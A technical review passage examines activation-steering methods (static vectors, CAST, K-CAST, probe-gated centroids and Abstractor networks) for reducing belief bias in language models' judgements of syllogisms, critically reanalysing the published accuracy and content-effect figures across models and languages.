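Sorting answers by correctness requires a label for every training argument, while the task-difference vector of Bertolazzi and colleagues does not require one. Sorting this way also makes the vector depend on each model's mistakes. A model that answers 89% of the training arguments correctly gives only about 260 wrong answers for the negative average, while one that answers 58% correctly gives about 1,000. The negative average also combines two opposite errors, rejecting valid arguments and accepting invalid ones.

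The eight models have 1 to 9 billion parameters, fewer than most of those in the previous study. They come from Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families. The researchers tested each model with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and with four worked examples chosen at random from the training set (few-shot).

### Results with one strength for every argument

The simplest version, static steering, applies the same α to every argument. The table gives the zero-shot results at the best α for each model. The content effect here is Valentino's average of two gaps, in percentage points, not the CE of Bertolazzi and colleagues.

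| Model | Best α | Accuracy, unsteered | Accuracy, steered | Content effect, unsteered | Content effect, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.9 | 58.17 | 73.56 | 44.04 | 6.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 77.79 | 77.79 | 17.50 | 17.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 | 78.27 | 85.10 | 30.77 | 14.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.8 | 73.27 | 74.13 | 32.43 | 20.83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.6 | 85.00 | 83.27 | 8.46 | 1.92 |
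| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.3 | 75.67 | 77.79 | 14.42 | 12.88 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 | 85.29 | 85.29 | 7.12 | 7.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.5 | 88.85 | 89.90 | 5.39 | 0.96 |

Only Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B became much more accurate, by about 15 and 7 points respectively. Three other models gained roughly one to two points, and Gemma 2 9B lost nearly two as its content effect fell. For the two 3B models, no value of α did better than no steering.

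The paper does not give the four group accuracies alongside these figures, but the average accuracy and content effect limit what they can be. If the groups are equal in size, each group's accuracy must be within twice the content effect of the average, whether the cross-plausibility gap is defined as in the paper or as in the later SemEval version. The steered Qwen2.5 7B must therefore score between about 88% and 92% on every group, including those with conflict items. The range for the steered Llama 3.2 1B is much wider, from about 61% to 86%. Steering lowered its content effect, which had been close to the value for a model that ignores the argument, but it still misjudges more than a quarter of the test items.

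Qwen2.5 7B had little bias to remove, which is surprising because Bertolazzi and colleagues found a model of the same family and size to be the most biased of the ten they tested. That model's four accuracies give a content effect of about 36 points by Valentino's formula, compared with 5.39 here. The two teams used different arguments and prompts, and either could explain the gap. The content effect therefore depends partly on the test, and a vector that removes it on one set of syllogisms may leave much of it on another.

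Without steering, adding four examples to the prompt lowered accuracy in six of the eight models and raised the content effect in six. Valentino and colleagues conclude that steering works better than worked examples. It did for these models, although four randomly chosen examples are a weak form of prompting. Some of the few-shot gains from steering also look better than they are because the models started from a poor baseline. Qwen2.5 1.5B made the largest accuracy gain in the static experiments, from 51.92% to 72.69%, but still ended up below the 75.67% it reached with no examples and no steering.

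### Why the best α is sometimes negative

Across 16 settings, counting each model zero-shot and few-shot, the best α was positive in nine, zero in two and negative in five. If the vector led towards correct answers in general, the best α would be positive in all of them. A negative α moves the activation away from the average for correct answers and towards the average for incorrect ones, yet Llama 3.2 1B gained its 15 points with a negative α. The sign can also differ within a single model, as in Qwen2.5 7B, where the best α was −1.5 zero-shot and 0.9 few-shot.

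The researchers scored valid and invalid arguments separately and found that a negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, while a positive α raised it on invalid ones. The best sign for a model therefore depends on which kind of argument it misjudges more often. These opposite effects also explain why the two 3B models did not respond to steering. In Llama 3.2 3B, losses on one kind of argument cancelled the gains on the other at a fixed α, as one would expect if the vector mainly pushed the model towards one of its two answers.

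The way the vector is built explains part of the pattern. If most of a model's mistakes are invalid arguments that it accepted, the average wrong activation comes mostly from "valid" verdicts. A vector that points away from that average points towards "invalid", so a positive α helps with invalid arguments. But by the same reasoning, a model that rejects too many valid arguments should produce a vector that points towards "valid", and a positive α should help that model too, so this account does not explain the five negative values. Valentino and colleagues report the pattern but do not explain it.

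*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), an earlier study of steering vectors for 40 datasets, also found that a vector's effect often varied greatly from one input to the next. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Steering can therefore improve a model's average performance while making it worse on many individual arguments.

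### Choosing α by a ratio

The "best" α in these experiments is the one with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect. This ratio can rise even when accuracy falls, most clearly for Llama 3.1 8B in the few-shot setting. At the chosen α, its accuracy fell from 40.58% to 30.67% and its content effect fell from 20.26 to 14.81. The ratio therefore rose from 2.00 to 2.07, which counts as a 3.5% improvement. Both accuracies are below the 50% expected from guessing, which can happen when a model often produces neither "valid" nor "invalid".

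A small content effect also inflates the ratio. SemEval's later score reduces this inflation, and the published results look different when rescored with it.

| Setting | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in plain ratio | Change in SemEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, zero-shot | +15.4 | +777% | +103% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | +6.8 | +139% | +31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, zero-shot | +1.1 | +468% | +73% |
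| Gemma 2 9B, zero-shot | −1.7 | +332% | +54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot | −9.9 | +3.5% | −18% |

In the zero-shot setting, Gemma 2 9B improved more than twice as much as Llama 3.1 8B by the plain ratio, although Gemma lost accuracy and Llama gained almost seven points. The SemEval score ranks them in the same order because it also rewards a content effect near zero, but unlike the ratio, it counts the few-shot result for Llama 3.1 8B as a loss. Neither score can replace the accuracy and content effect figures. Accuracy fell in three of the 14 settings where the researchers chose an α other than zero. The third was Gemma 2 9B few-shot, where accuracy dropped from 84.61% to 80.38%.

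The paper describes no separate validation set for choosing α. It reports the best value between −3 and 3 together with the test results for that value, so the researchers appear to have chosen α on the test arguments. All the chosen values are multiples of 0.3, which suggests that the researchers compared 21 strengths, including zero. Since zero means no steering, the ratio at the best α could not be lower than the ratio without steering. The lack of a decrease in any of the 16 settings is therefore no evidence for the method.

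Choosing the highest of 21 ratios also favours values of α at which the content effect was low by chance. A model with a 90% chance of judging any argument correctly, whatever its validity or plausibility, would have no bias, but its scores in the four groups would still differ a little by chance. On 2,400 arguments, its content effect would be about 1.2 points on average. The steered Qwen2.5 7B had a content effect of 0.96, below that average, so part of its result is probably luck. At a content effect of 1.2, its ratio would be about 75 instead of 94.

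The test may also have been smaller than the paper states. No whole number of correct answers out of 2,400 gives an accuracy of 88.85%, since 2,132 make 88.83% and 2,133 make 88.88%. Several other published accuracies have the same problem, but all 32 accuracies in the static experiments fit a test of 1,040 arguments to within a hundredth of a point. If the test had 1,040 arguments, Qwen2.5 7B gained 11 correct answers and Gemma 2 9B lost 18, and an unbiased model would show a content effect of about 1.8 points by chance. Llama 3.2 1B would have gained 160, far more than the choice of α could have produced by chance.

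### Letting the argument decide the sign

If a negative α helps with valid arguments and a positive α with invalid ones, a method that distinguished between the two kinds could help with both. Valentino and colleagues tried two such methods, both forms of conditional steering, in which the change to the activation depends on the input.

The first adapts CAST (conditional activation steering), a method that Bruce Lee and colleagues published in 2025. In its original form, CAST adds a vector only if the input's activation resembles a stored "condition vector" closely enough. Valentino and colleagues always steer, but use the comparison to set the sign:

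1. Average the activations of the valid training arguments to get one condition vector, c₊, and those of the invalid ones to get another, c₋.
2. For a new argument with activation h, measure how similar h is to each. The paper compares h with its projection onto the condition vector, which gives the cosine between h and that vector with any minus sign dropped.
3. If h is more similar to c₊, use h − α·v. Otherwise use h + α·v.

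The vector v is still the contrast between correct and wrong answers. Only its sign depends on the condition vectors.

Averaging can discard information needed for the comparison. For example, if activations had two entries, the valid arguments might form two equal clusters near (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the invalid arguments near (1, 1). The average of the valid arguments would be (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as (1, 1). A new argument at (0.9, 0.1) would then be equally similar to both condition vectors, even though it belongs with the first cluster. Real activations could easily be arranged this way, because valid syllogisms come in many forms.

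K-CAST, the researchers' own method, avoids this by keeping the activation of every training argument together with its correct label, +1 for valid and −1 for invalid. It compares a new activation with all of them by cosine similarity and lets the k most similar ones, its nearest neighbours, vote:

ŷ = sign(sum of the neighbours' labels)

h′ = h − ŷ·α·v

Suppose the argument that some apples are institutions, which is valid but absurd, has the activation (0.9, 0.1) from the example. If k is 5 and four of its five neighbours are valid, the labels add up to 4 − 1 = 3, so ŷ is +1 and K-CAST subtracts the vector. With α = 0.5 and v = (0.2, −0.4), the new activation is (0.8, 0.3). Subtracting the vector tends to help with valid arguments, so this should make the model more willing to accept the absurd conclusion. If three of the five neighbours were invalid instead, the labels would add up to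 −1 and K-CAST would add the vector to give (1.0, −0.1), which would push the model towards rejecting a valid argument.

The method thus depends on the vote being right. The vote is a prediction of whether the argument is valid, made by a classifier that was given the correct labels. It is therefore unclear how much of the final answer comes from the model.

The researchers report results for the two models that static steering had failed to help, both zero-shot.

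| Model | Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 77.79 | 17.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | CAST | 81.04 | 15.74 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | K-CAST | 92.60 | 4.04 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 85.29 | 7.12 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | CAST | 85.86 | 4.42 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | K-CAST | 85.28 | 5.19 |

K-CAST gave Llama 3.2 3B the highest accuracy in the paper, higher than that of steered models more than twice its size. A preference for one answer over the other cannot explain this result. With a content effect of 4.04 points, accuracy must be at least 84.5% on each of the four combinations, while the unsteered model averaged 77.79%. CAST used the same steering vector but raised accuracy by about three points (about four if the accuracy is a misprint and the ratio printed beside it is correct), so most of K-CAST's improvement came from the nearest-neighbour vote.

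This benefit is not general. On Qwen2.5 3B, K-CAST did not change accuracy, and CAST raised it by about half a point. Both reduced the model's content effect by two or three points, from a value that was already low. The abstract's "up to 15%" improvement in accuracy from conditional steering refers only to Llama 3.2 3B. The comparison also does not show whether K-CAST would have preserved accuracy on Gemma 2 9B, where static steering reduced both bias and accuracy.

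### Reworded prompts

A vector computed at the last token of one prompt might work only with that prompt. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* warned that some vectors may be effective only because of accidental features of the prompt template. This risk applies here because the original prompt ends with "The conclusion is" and the model supplies the verdict. The researchers therefore prepared six other prompts, some of which end with a different word, such as "logically" or "formally", so that the vector is added at a different token.

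The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to produce the variants in two ways. GPT-4.5 either paraphrased an existing instruction or was given five arguments with their answers and asked to infer what the instruction might have been. The researchers computed each steering vector with the original prompt, then picked one of the variants at random for each test.

Steering still worked when the instruction was reworded. For Llama 3.2 1B, the curves of accuracy and content effect against α kept their general shape, with some added noise, and the researchers report a similar trend for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. The vectors are therefore unlikely to encode only the wording of one instruction. However, the variants all ask for the same judgement in similar terms and lead to a verdict of "valid" or "invalid", so the test cannot rule out that the vectors act on those two words.

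The best α shifted with the wording of the instruction, so someone who tunes α on one prompt and then changes the instruction may get a smaller benefit than retuning would give. The few-shot results suggest the problem can be larger. Adding four examples to the prompt reversed the sign of the best α for Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, even though the task was the same.

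## Steering by a validity classifier across ten languages

K-CAST sets the steering direction by a vote among stored arguments. *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* (Maraia and colleagues, EACL, Rabat, March 2026) replaces the vote with a trained classifier and tests whether a classifier and steering targets built from English arguments also work in nine other languages. Accuracy rose a great deal, from 64% to 92% in English for one model. But the classifier learned from the correct answers, so the gains may come from the classifier rather than from better reasoning by the model.

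### The probe and the two centroids

The arguments follow 24 logical schemes filled with WordNet nouns, as in the work of Valentino and colleagues. GPT-4 translated them into German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, and the researchers translated them back into English to check the meaning. They used 70% of the data to build the method and 30% to test it.

The classifier is a linear probe that the researchers trained on English activations labelled with the correct validity. For a new argument in any language, the probe predicts a class, c, which determines the intervention. Maraia and colleagues call this method probe gating.

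Their simplest intervention uses centroids, which are averages. For each class, they average the activations of the training arguments that the model judged correctly. This gives one centroid for valid arguments and one for invalid ones. Steering moves the activation h towards the centroid of the predicted class:

h′ = h + α (C_c − h)

Suppose the valid centroid is (3, 1) and a new argument, which the probe classifies as valid, has the activation (1, 3). The centroid minus the activation is (2, −2). With α = 0.5, the new activation is (2, 2), halfway to the centroid. With α = 1, it is (3, 1), the centroid.

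The researchers set α to 1. At that value the original activation cancels out:

h′ = h + C_c − h = C_c

Every argument that the probe calls valid therefore gets the same activation, and so does every argument that it calls invalid. The valid centroid is also the average of cases in which the model went on to answer "valid". If the researchers steer at the last token, as their appendix implies, that token then carries nothing about the argument except the probe's prediction. Later layers can still draw on the earlier tokens. (Elsewhere the paper defines the activation as an average over all tokens, which would leave more of the original in place.)

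### Rotation and ridge regression

The other interventions aim at a different target for each argument. The researchers rewrote the English training arguments with letters in place of nouns, so that "all flowers are plants" became "all X are Y", and recorded the model's activations for both versions. They then fitted functions that predict the abstract activation from the ordinary one. One of these functions is a feed-forward neural network. Another, the rotational-residual network, works in four steps:

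1. Compress the activation to 128 numbers, z, with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the training activations vary most.
2. Let a small network compute a rotation matrix R and a shift δ from z.
3. Calculate the new point, z′ = Rz + δ.
4. Expand z′ to the full length of an activation, which gives the target ĥ.

Both networks have separate versions for valid and invalid arguments, and the probe's output determines which version is used. The model then continues with the blend h′ = 0.15h + 0.85ĥ. A fixed rotation would preserve all distances between activations, but R and δ vary with the argument, so the constraint does not guarantee this, despite its name.

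To find out why the networks failed in some models, the researchers added a purely linear alternative, ridge regression. It picks the matrix W and the offset b that minimise

Σ |W hᵢ + b − hᵢ*|² + λ |W|²

where hᵢ* is the activation for the abstract version of argument i. The first term measures the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes the fit less sensitive to peculiarities of the training data.

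### Results by language

The table gives accuracy for the centroid method in the four main models. The last column gives the probe's accuracy on its own.

| Model | Language | Unsteered | Steered | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 78.06 | 97.30 | 97.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Nine others | 65.27 | 83.43 | 87.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | English | 72.70 | 89.63 | 97.37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Nine others | 67.35 | 82.30 | 91.67 |
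| Mistral-7B | English | 63.95 | 92.45 | 93.20 |
| Mistral-7B | Nine others | 60.12 | 71.62 | 80.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 58.87 | 87.41 | 91.69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Nine others | 57.62 | 77.00 | 82.66 |

The gain of "up to +36%" in the abstract is the relative increase in Llama's average over all ten languages, which rose by about 22 percentage points.

The averages for the nine other languages hide large differences, as the appendix makes clear.

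| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, unsteered | Qwen2.5-7B, steered | Mistral-7B, unsteered | Mistral-7B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 64.42 | 89.58 | 61.29 | 81.45 |
| Spanish | 64.83 | 91.15 | 59.99 | 85.16 |
| French | 67.00 | 90.07 | 63.46 | 85.74 |
| Italian | 64.33 | 88.75 | 60.49 | 74.22 |
| Russian | 62.42 | 83.79 | 58.75 | 73.83 |
| Chinese | 66.42 | 88.79 | 58.86 | 74.22 |
| Bengali | 63.92 | 78.02 | 61.47 | 57.23 |
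| Swahili | 62.92 | 67.78 | 56.22 | 63.09 |
| Telugu | 71.17 | 72.92 | 58.58 | 49.61 |

Qwen gained more than 20 points in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Russian and Chinese, but less than five in Swahili and less than two in Telugu. Steering made Mistral worse in Bengali and Telugu.

Mistral's average ratio of accuracy to content effect over the nine languages fell from 5.45 to 3.89, although its accuracy rose by more than 11 points. The fall comes mostly from Swahili and Telugu, where the unsteered model was not far above guessing and showed little content effect, which gave high starting ratios of 9.89 and 19.30. The average ratio over the other seven languages rose from about 2.5 to 4.6.

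The Telugu result is bad by any measure, though. An accuracy of 49.61% and a ratio of 0.99 imply a content effect of about 50 points, which is what a model would score if it gave the same answer to every argument. The probe's English boundary probably left nearly all the Telugu activations on one side, so nearly every argument received the same centroid.

Some of the figures for Bengali and Telugu cannot be right. With the rotational method, Llama's Telugu accuracy is 85.71% and its ratio is 0.05, which would require a content effect of more than 1,500 points when the maximum is 100. Gemma's steered results in the two languages are identical to two decimal places. The results for the European languages and Chinese are more reliable evidence of how well the method transfers across languages.

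Two other models, Velvet-2B and EuroLLM-9B, gained about 13 and 12 points in English with the centroid method. In the other languages, EuroLLM gained little on average and lost accuracy in French and Italian.

### Why the learned maps failed in Llama

Qwen did about as well with the two networks as with centroids, but Llama did not. The feed-forward network lowered Llama's English accuracy from 58.87% to 51.24%, and its average in the other languages from 57.62% to 51.20%. The ratio was close to 1 in all ten languages, so the steered model again behaved much like one that gives a constant answer or judges by plausibility alone. The paper does not report the four group accuracies needed to distinguish these cases.

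Maraia and colleagues calculated steering efficiency, η, to determine whether the fault lay in the intervention or in the probe that selects it. Steering efficiency is the steered model's accuracy on only the arguments that the probe classified correctly.

| Model | Method | η, English | η, nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Centroid | 100 | 96.91 |
| Mistral-7B | Feed-forward | 91.68 | 48.14 |
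| Mistral-7B | Rotational | 90.91 | 37.43 |
| Mistral-7B | Ridge | 81.77 | 76.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Centroid | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Feed-forward | 47.22 | 45.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rotational | 36.25 | 29.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ridge | 54.56 | 48.34 |

In Mistral, ridge regression does worse than the networks in English but much better in the other languages. The researchers conclude that the relation between ordinary and abstract activations is mostly linear in this model, and that the networks overfitted to details of English. However, the feed-forward figure is hard to reconcile with the reported accuracy of 69.36%. If the probe is right 80.62% of the time and the steered model answers correctly in 48.14% of those cases, accuracy should not exceed about 58%, even if the model gets every remaining argument right.

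In Llama, even ridge regression fails in English. The researchers therefore rule out overfitting by the networks as the main cause and suggest that the relation between ordinary and abstract activations is too noisy to learn, citing Llama's poor performance on the abstract arguments. That poor performance suggests a simpler explanation. If Llama misjudges "all X are Y" arguments, the target activations themselves lead to wrong answers, and predicting them perfectly would not help. Replacing the predicted abstract activation with the true one would distinguish the two explanations. If the answers were still wrong, the targets would be at fault.

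### Does the classifier supply the answer?

A more general objection is that Llama's success with centroids may come from the probe solving the problem and the steering making the model give the probe's answer. The probe learned from correct validity labels, and it decides whether each argument is valid before the steering begins. The intervention then gives the model an activation typical of the answer the probe has chosen.

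A model that simply repeated the probe's verdict would have an efficiency of exactly 100%, since it would be right whenever the probe was. Mistral's centroid score of almost 100% would therefore be expected if it were repeating the probe. Maraia and colleagues instead take the score as evidence that the model has a consistent path to logical validity in every language.

The revealing cases are those in which the probe is wrong. Let p be the probe's accuracy and q the steered model's accuracy on the arguments that the probe misclassifies. Then

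accuracy = p·η + (1 − p)·q

For Qwen in English, p is 0.9734, η is 1 and the steered accuracy is 0.9730. This means q is about 0, so the steered model apparently repeated all the probe's mistakes, including any on arguments it would have judged correctly without steering. The published figures for the other three models are inconsistent. If η is 1, accuracy cannot be lower than p, yet Gemma's is almost eight points lower. The researchers may have calculated the figures on different sets of arguments.

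Even so, none of the gated methods in the main results exceeds the probe's accuracy in any of the four models, in English or in the other languages. The paper acknowledges as a limitation that the probe caps the result. In Mistral, the centroid and feed-forward methods also score within half a point of each other in Bengali, Telugu and Chinese. They use different target activations but the same probe, which suggests that the probe largely determines the score. EuroLLM is a partial exception. Its efficiency in English was only 84%, so it often departed from the probe's correct predictions.

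In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested a gate on a related task. They asked Llama 3.2 1B whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. For example, "Alice is married to Alice" contradicts "Alice is married to Bob". The model missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test. Applying a steering vector only to the kinds of problem whose answer was "contradiction" raised accuracy to 100%. Leaving the activations alone and adding a constant to the model's score for the word "contradiction" on the same problems also gave 100%. Without the gate, the same constant gave 68%. Their gate came directly from the correct categories, whereas Maraia's probe has to predict the class and sometimes errs, but the same lesson applies to steering, because a crude push towards a word is enough when the gate identifies the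 right answer.

The objection also applies to K-CAST, since most of its gain in Llama 3.2 3B came from the neighbours' vote. Valentino and colleagues do not report how often the vote was right. If it was right in about 93% of cases, the model may have contributed nothing to the final accuracy of 92.60%. The objection is weaker for K-CAST than for the centroid method in one respect, because K-CAST shifts the activation by a fixed amount and so preserves the differences between arguments that received the same vote. If the model strongly favours the correct answer, that answer could therefore survive a mistaken vote, and the steered model could in principle be more accurate than the classifier. Reporting both accuracies would show whether it was.

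### Information the model has but does not use

The best reply to the objection is that the probe gets its information from the model. A linear probe can only weigh and add the numbers it receives, so it is unlikely to compute a syllogism's validity from scratch. If it is right 93% of the time on Mistral's English activations while Mistral's own answers are right 64% of the time, the model must already have computed something close to validity and failed to use it in its answers. Steering would connect that computation to the answers. Maraia and colleagues similarly describe their methods as amplifying a latent ability, not creating one where it is absent.

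The probe's transfer between languages strengthens this reply. The probe was trained without labelled arguments in the nine other languages, yet it correctly classified 81% to 92% of arguments in those languages, depending on the model. A powerful classifier trained separately would be much weaker evidence about the model. For example, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned a small multilingual network on almost 389,000 synthetic arguments in 12 languages and scored 100% on SemEval's multilingual test. That network could learn the logic of syllogisms from its training data, which a linear probe on frozen activations has far less capacity to do.

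Information may also be present in a form that the later layers do not read. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains how the best direction for predicting a property can differ from the direction that separates the class averages. If Δμ is the difference between the averages and Σ the covariance within the classes, a standard linear classifier uses

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Suppose that Δμ is (2, 1), and that the two entries vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. Then w is (0.5, 4). The classifier relies mainly on the second entry, where the class means are closer together but the classes overlap less. A push along Δμ mainly changes the first entry. If a model's later layers responded mostly to the first entry, the model would give poor answers even though a probe could predict validity well. Moving the activation to a centroid would correct those answers by using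 one direction to detect validity and another to control the output.

The reply is weakest where it infers that the model has computed validity from the fact that a probe can predict it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) cautions that a probe can pick up anything that correlates with its labels. In that study, a probe could predict whether a model's answer would be correct. But steering along seven directions, including the probe's own, did not consistently improve accuracy, though the evaluations were small.

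The obvious correlate of validity here is the logical scheme. One scheme in this family of datasets is "no A are B, all B are C, so some C are not A". A probe could learn to associate that pattern of "no", "all" and "some" with the label "valid". The model would then only need to represent the pattern, not work out what follows from the premises. Translation keeps the pattern, so success in French or Chinese does not rule this out.

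### The missing test on new logical forms

To decide between these accounts, the researchers would have to build the probe and the centroids from some of the 24 schemes, then report the accuracy of the unsteered model, the probe and the steered model on the rest. If the probe's accuracy fell to about 50%, it would have learned patterns specific to the schemes it was trained on. If it stayed near 90% while the unsteered model scored 60%, the reply would be right that the activations contain general information about validity. The steered model would still have to be more accurate than the probe to show that it does more than repeat the probe's prediction. Otherwise, someone who wanted only the verdict could use the probe without steering the model.

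The paper's main text gives the probe's accuracy averaged over the nine other languages, and the appendix gives the steered models' accuracy for each language. Neither reports a test on withheld schemes. The closest test uses reworded English arguments, in which "no planets are stars" becomes "planets are in no way stars". With centroid steering, Qwen's accuracy fell from 97.30% on the original wording to 88.65% on the new wording, but the unsteered model lost about as much, so steering still raised accuracy by roughly 20 points. The reworded arguments kept the same logical forms, and the paper does not give the probe's accuracy on them.

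In their later work on abstract activation spaces, Maraia and colleagues no longer predict validity when the model runs. They still split the data by validity rather than logical form, so training and test arguments can share schemes.

A second test would need no new data. To measure effects on fluency, the researchers ran the model on a set of Wikipedia articles, steering it once towards "valid" and once towards "invalid" on each. Doing the same with the syllogisms would show how often the model follows deliberately wrong steering. If it called nearly every argument valid when steered towards the valid centroid, whatever the premises, its answers would depend on the probe alone.

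## Steering towards the abstract form of an argument

Methods that steer with a classifier choose a verdict before the model answers, so their gains may come from the classifier. Maraia and colleagues use no explicit classifier in their work on abstract activation spaces. Their February 2026 preprint builds on their study across languages, which they presented a month later. In both, they train a network to turn the model's activation for an ordinary argument into one that the model might have had for an argument with letters in place of nouns. Letters are neither plausible nor implausible, so the model should judge only the form. In English, the steered models made very few mistakes, far fewer than the unsteered models make on the arguments in letters. This is hard to explain if the network only removes content.

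### Training the network

The earlier invalid argument, "all flowers need water, roses need water, therefore roses are flowers", can be written with letters as "all X need Y, Z need Y, therefore Z are X". It is still invalid, but its conclusion is no longer a familiar truth that could bias the model towards accepting the argument.

The researchers call their network an Abstractor and train a separate one for each layer that they steer. It takes the model's activation at the last token of the ordinary argument and passes it through three hidden layers to two outputs. One output is a direction, d̂, which is a list of numbers as long as an activation and scaled to length 1. The other is a magnitude, m̂, a single positive number. Multiplying them gives the target activation:

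â = m̂ · d̂

Here one network handles both valid and invalid arguments. The feed-forward network in Maraia and colleagues' cross-language study had the same two outputs, but it came in two versions and needed a probe to choose between them.

Training still requires the correct validity labels. For each ordinary argument, the researchers select a positive target, which is an argument in letters with the same validity, and a negative target, which is one with the opposite validity. The argument about roses is invalid, so its own version in letters qualifies as a positive target. A negative target could be "all X need Y, all Z are X, therefore all Z need Y", which is valid. Training then minimises the sum of three terms:

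1. The first pulls the predicted direction towards the direction of the positive target.
2. The second pushes it away from the direction of the negative target, d⁻. It equals cos(d̂, d⁻) − 0.2 when that is above zero, and otherwise nothing.
3. The third is the squared difference between m̂ and the length of the positive target.

Suppose activations had two entries and the network predicts the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the magnitude 10. If the positive target has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and the magnitude 12, the two directions have a cosine of 0.96, so the first term is close to its minimum. The third term is (10 − 12)², or 4. If the negative target has the direction (−0.6, 0.8), its cosine with the prediction is 0.28, and the second term is 0.08. The researchers multiply the second term by 0.75 before adding it to the other two.

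They describe the Abstractors as lightweight, which is true only in comparison with the language model. Going by the published layer sizes, the network has nearly 9 million weights for each of the five steered layers of Qwen2.5-7B, learned from at most about 1,850 arguments. A linear probe on one of those layers has about 3,600 weights, so the Abstractor can learn much more complicated rules for telling arguments apart.

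### Two passes through the model

The Abstractor needs the activation at the last token, but the researchers also want to steer the tokens before it. They therefore run the model twice. In the first pass they leave the model alone, record its last-token activations and compute the target for each layer. In the second pass the model reads the same argument again, and the researchers mix the target into the activation of every token from the start of the syllogism onwards:

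h′ₜ = (1 − αₜ) hₜ + αₜ â

αₜ = α (t − t₀) / (T − t₀)

Here t is the token's position, t₀ is the position where the instruction ends and the syllogism begins, and T is the position of the last token. The weight αₜ rises steadily from zero to α.

With the numbers above, the target for the argument about roses is 10 × (0.6, 0.8), or (6, 8). If α is 0.5, the activations for the opening words, "all flowers", hardly change because their weights are close to zero. A token in the middle of the argument, in the second premise, has a weight of 0.25, so an activation of (4, 0) becomes (4.5, 2). The last token has a weight of 0.5, so (2, 4) becomes (4, 6).

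Steering moves the activations of all the tokens towards the same point, whereas each letter would have its own activation if the model read "X" in place of "flowers". The target represents the whole argument at the last token, and steering spreads that representation back over the sentence. If the representation contains an estimate of whether the argument is valid, steering spreads that estimate too.

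The best α for these models was about 0.4 to 0.6, but the effect compounds because the researchers steer five or six consecutive layers. Each layer adds its own result to what it receives from the layer below, so with α at 0.5, five rounds of mixing leave only about 3% of the last-token activation that entered the first of these layers. The intervention therefore comes close to replacing that activation, although the targets themselves depend on the original activations.

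The researchers chose the layers where the positive and negative targets had the lowest average cosine similarity, which were layers 18 to 22 in Qwen2.5-7B and 13 to 17 in Mistral-7B. The choice therefore also uses the validity labels, and it favours layers where valid and invalid arguments written with letters have the most different representations.

### Results in English

The English data consists of 2,780 arguments, split equally among the four combinations of validity and plausibility. The researchers used three-fold cross-validation and averaged the results. For each model, they tried ten values of α, from 0.1 to 1, and kept the one with the highest bias-penalised accuracy (accuracy scaled down by the gap between consistent and conflict items) on English validation data.

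The paper's main table gives only bias-penalised accuracy. But the paper also gives each model's accuracy on the arguments in letters and the ratio between that and its plain accuracy, so one can calculate the steered models' plain accuracy to within about half a point.

| Model | Bias-penalised, unsteered | Bias-penalised, steered | Accuracy, steered (derived) | Accuracy on letters, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
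| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8 | 95.4 | 96 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.3 | 97.8 | 98 | 89.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51.8 | 98.0 | 98 | 84.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.4 | 97.0 | 98 | 94.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 96.1 | 97 | 85.3 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 63.9 | 97.6 | 98 | 85.1 |
| Average | 58.1 | 97.0 | 97 | 86.9 |

The paper does not explain how the validation data relates to the three test parts, but gains of 18 to 66 points are too large to come from picking the best of ten steering strengths. A preference for one answer could not produce them either, since even Qwen2.5-7B judged at least 95.4% of the arguments correctly. With four groups of equal size, its accuracy on the worst group must be at least about 82%.

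Plain accuracy rose much less than the penalised score. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from roughly 81% to 96%. The unsteered scores imply that this model judged about 99% of consistent items correctly but only about 62% of conflict items. After steering, the two figures were within about a point of each other. The improvement therefore came from conflict items, while accuracy on consistent items fell by perhaps three points.

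The researchers take the larger rise in the penalised score as evidence that steering changes the reasoning process itself. This is weak evidence, because anything that corrects answers on conflict items, even looking up the correct answers, raises this score faster than it raises accuracy.

### Results in nine other languages

The researchers trained the Abstractors only on English and used the α chosen on English data for every language, so the other languages are a stricter test than English. Each language has 960 translated arguments. They group French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese as high-resource languages, for which training text is plentiful, and Bengali, Swahili and Telugu as low-resource ones.

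| Model | High-resource, unsteered | High-resource, steered | Low-resource, unsteered | Low-resource, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.9 | 86.1 | 55.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.5 | 86.9 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.9 | 89.0 | 47.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.5 | 90.1 | 58.0 | 79.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.0 | 75.4 | 47.6 | 53.0 |
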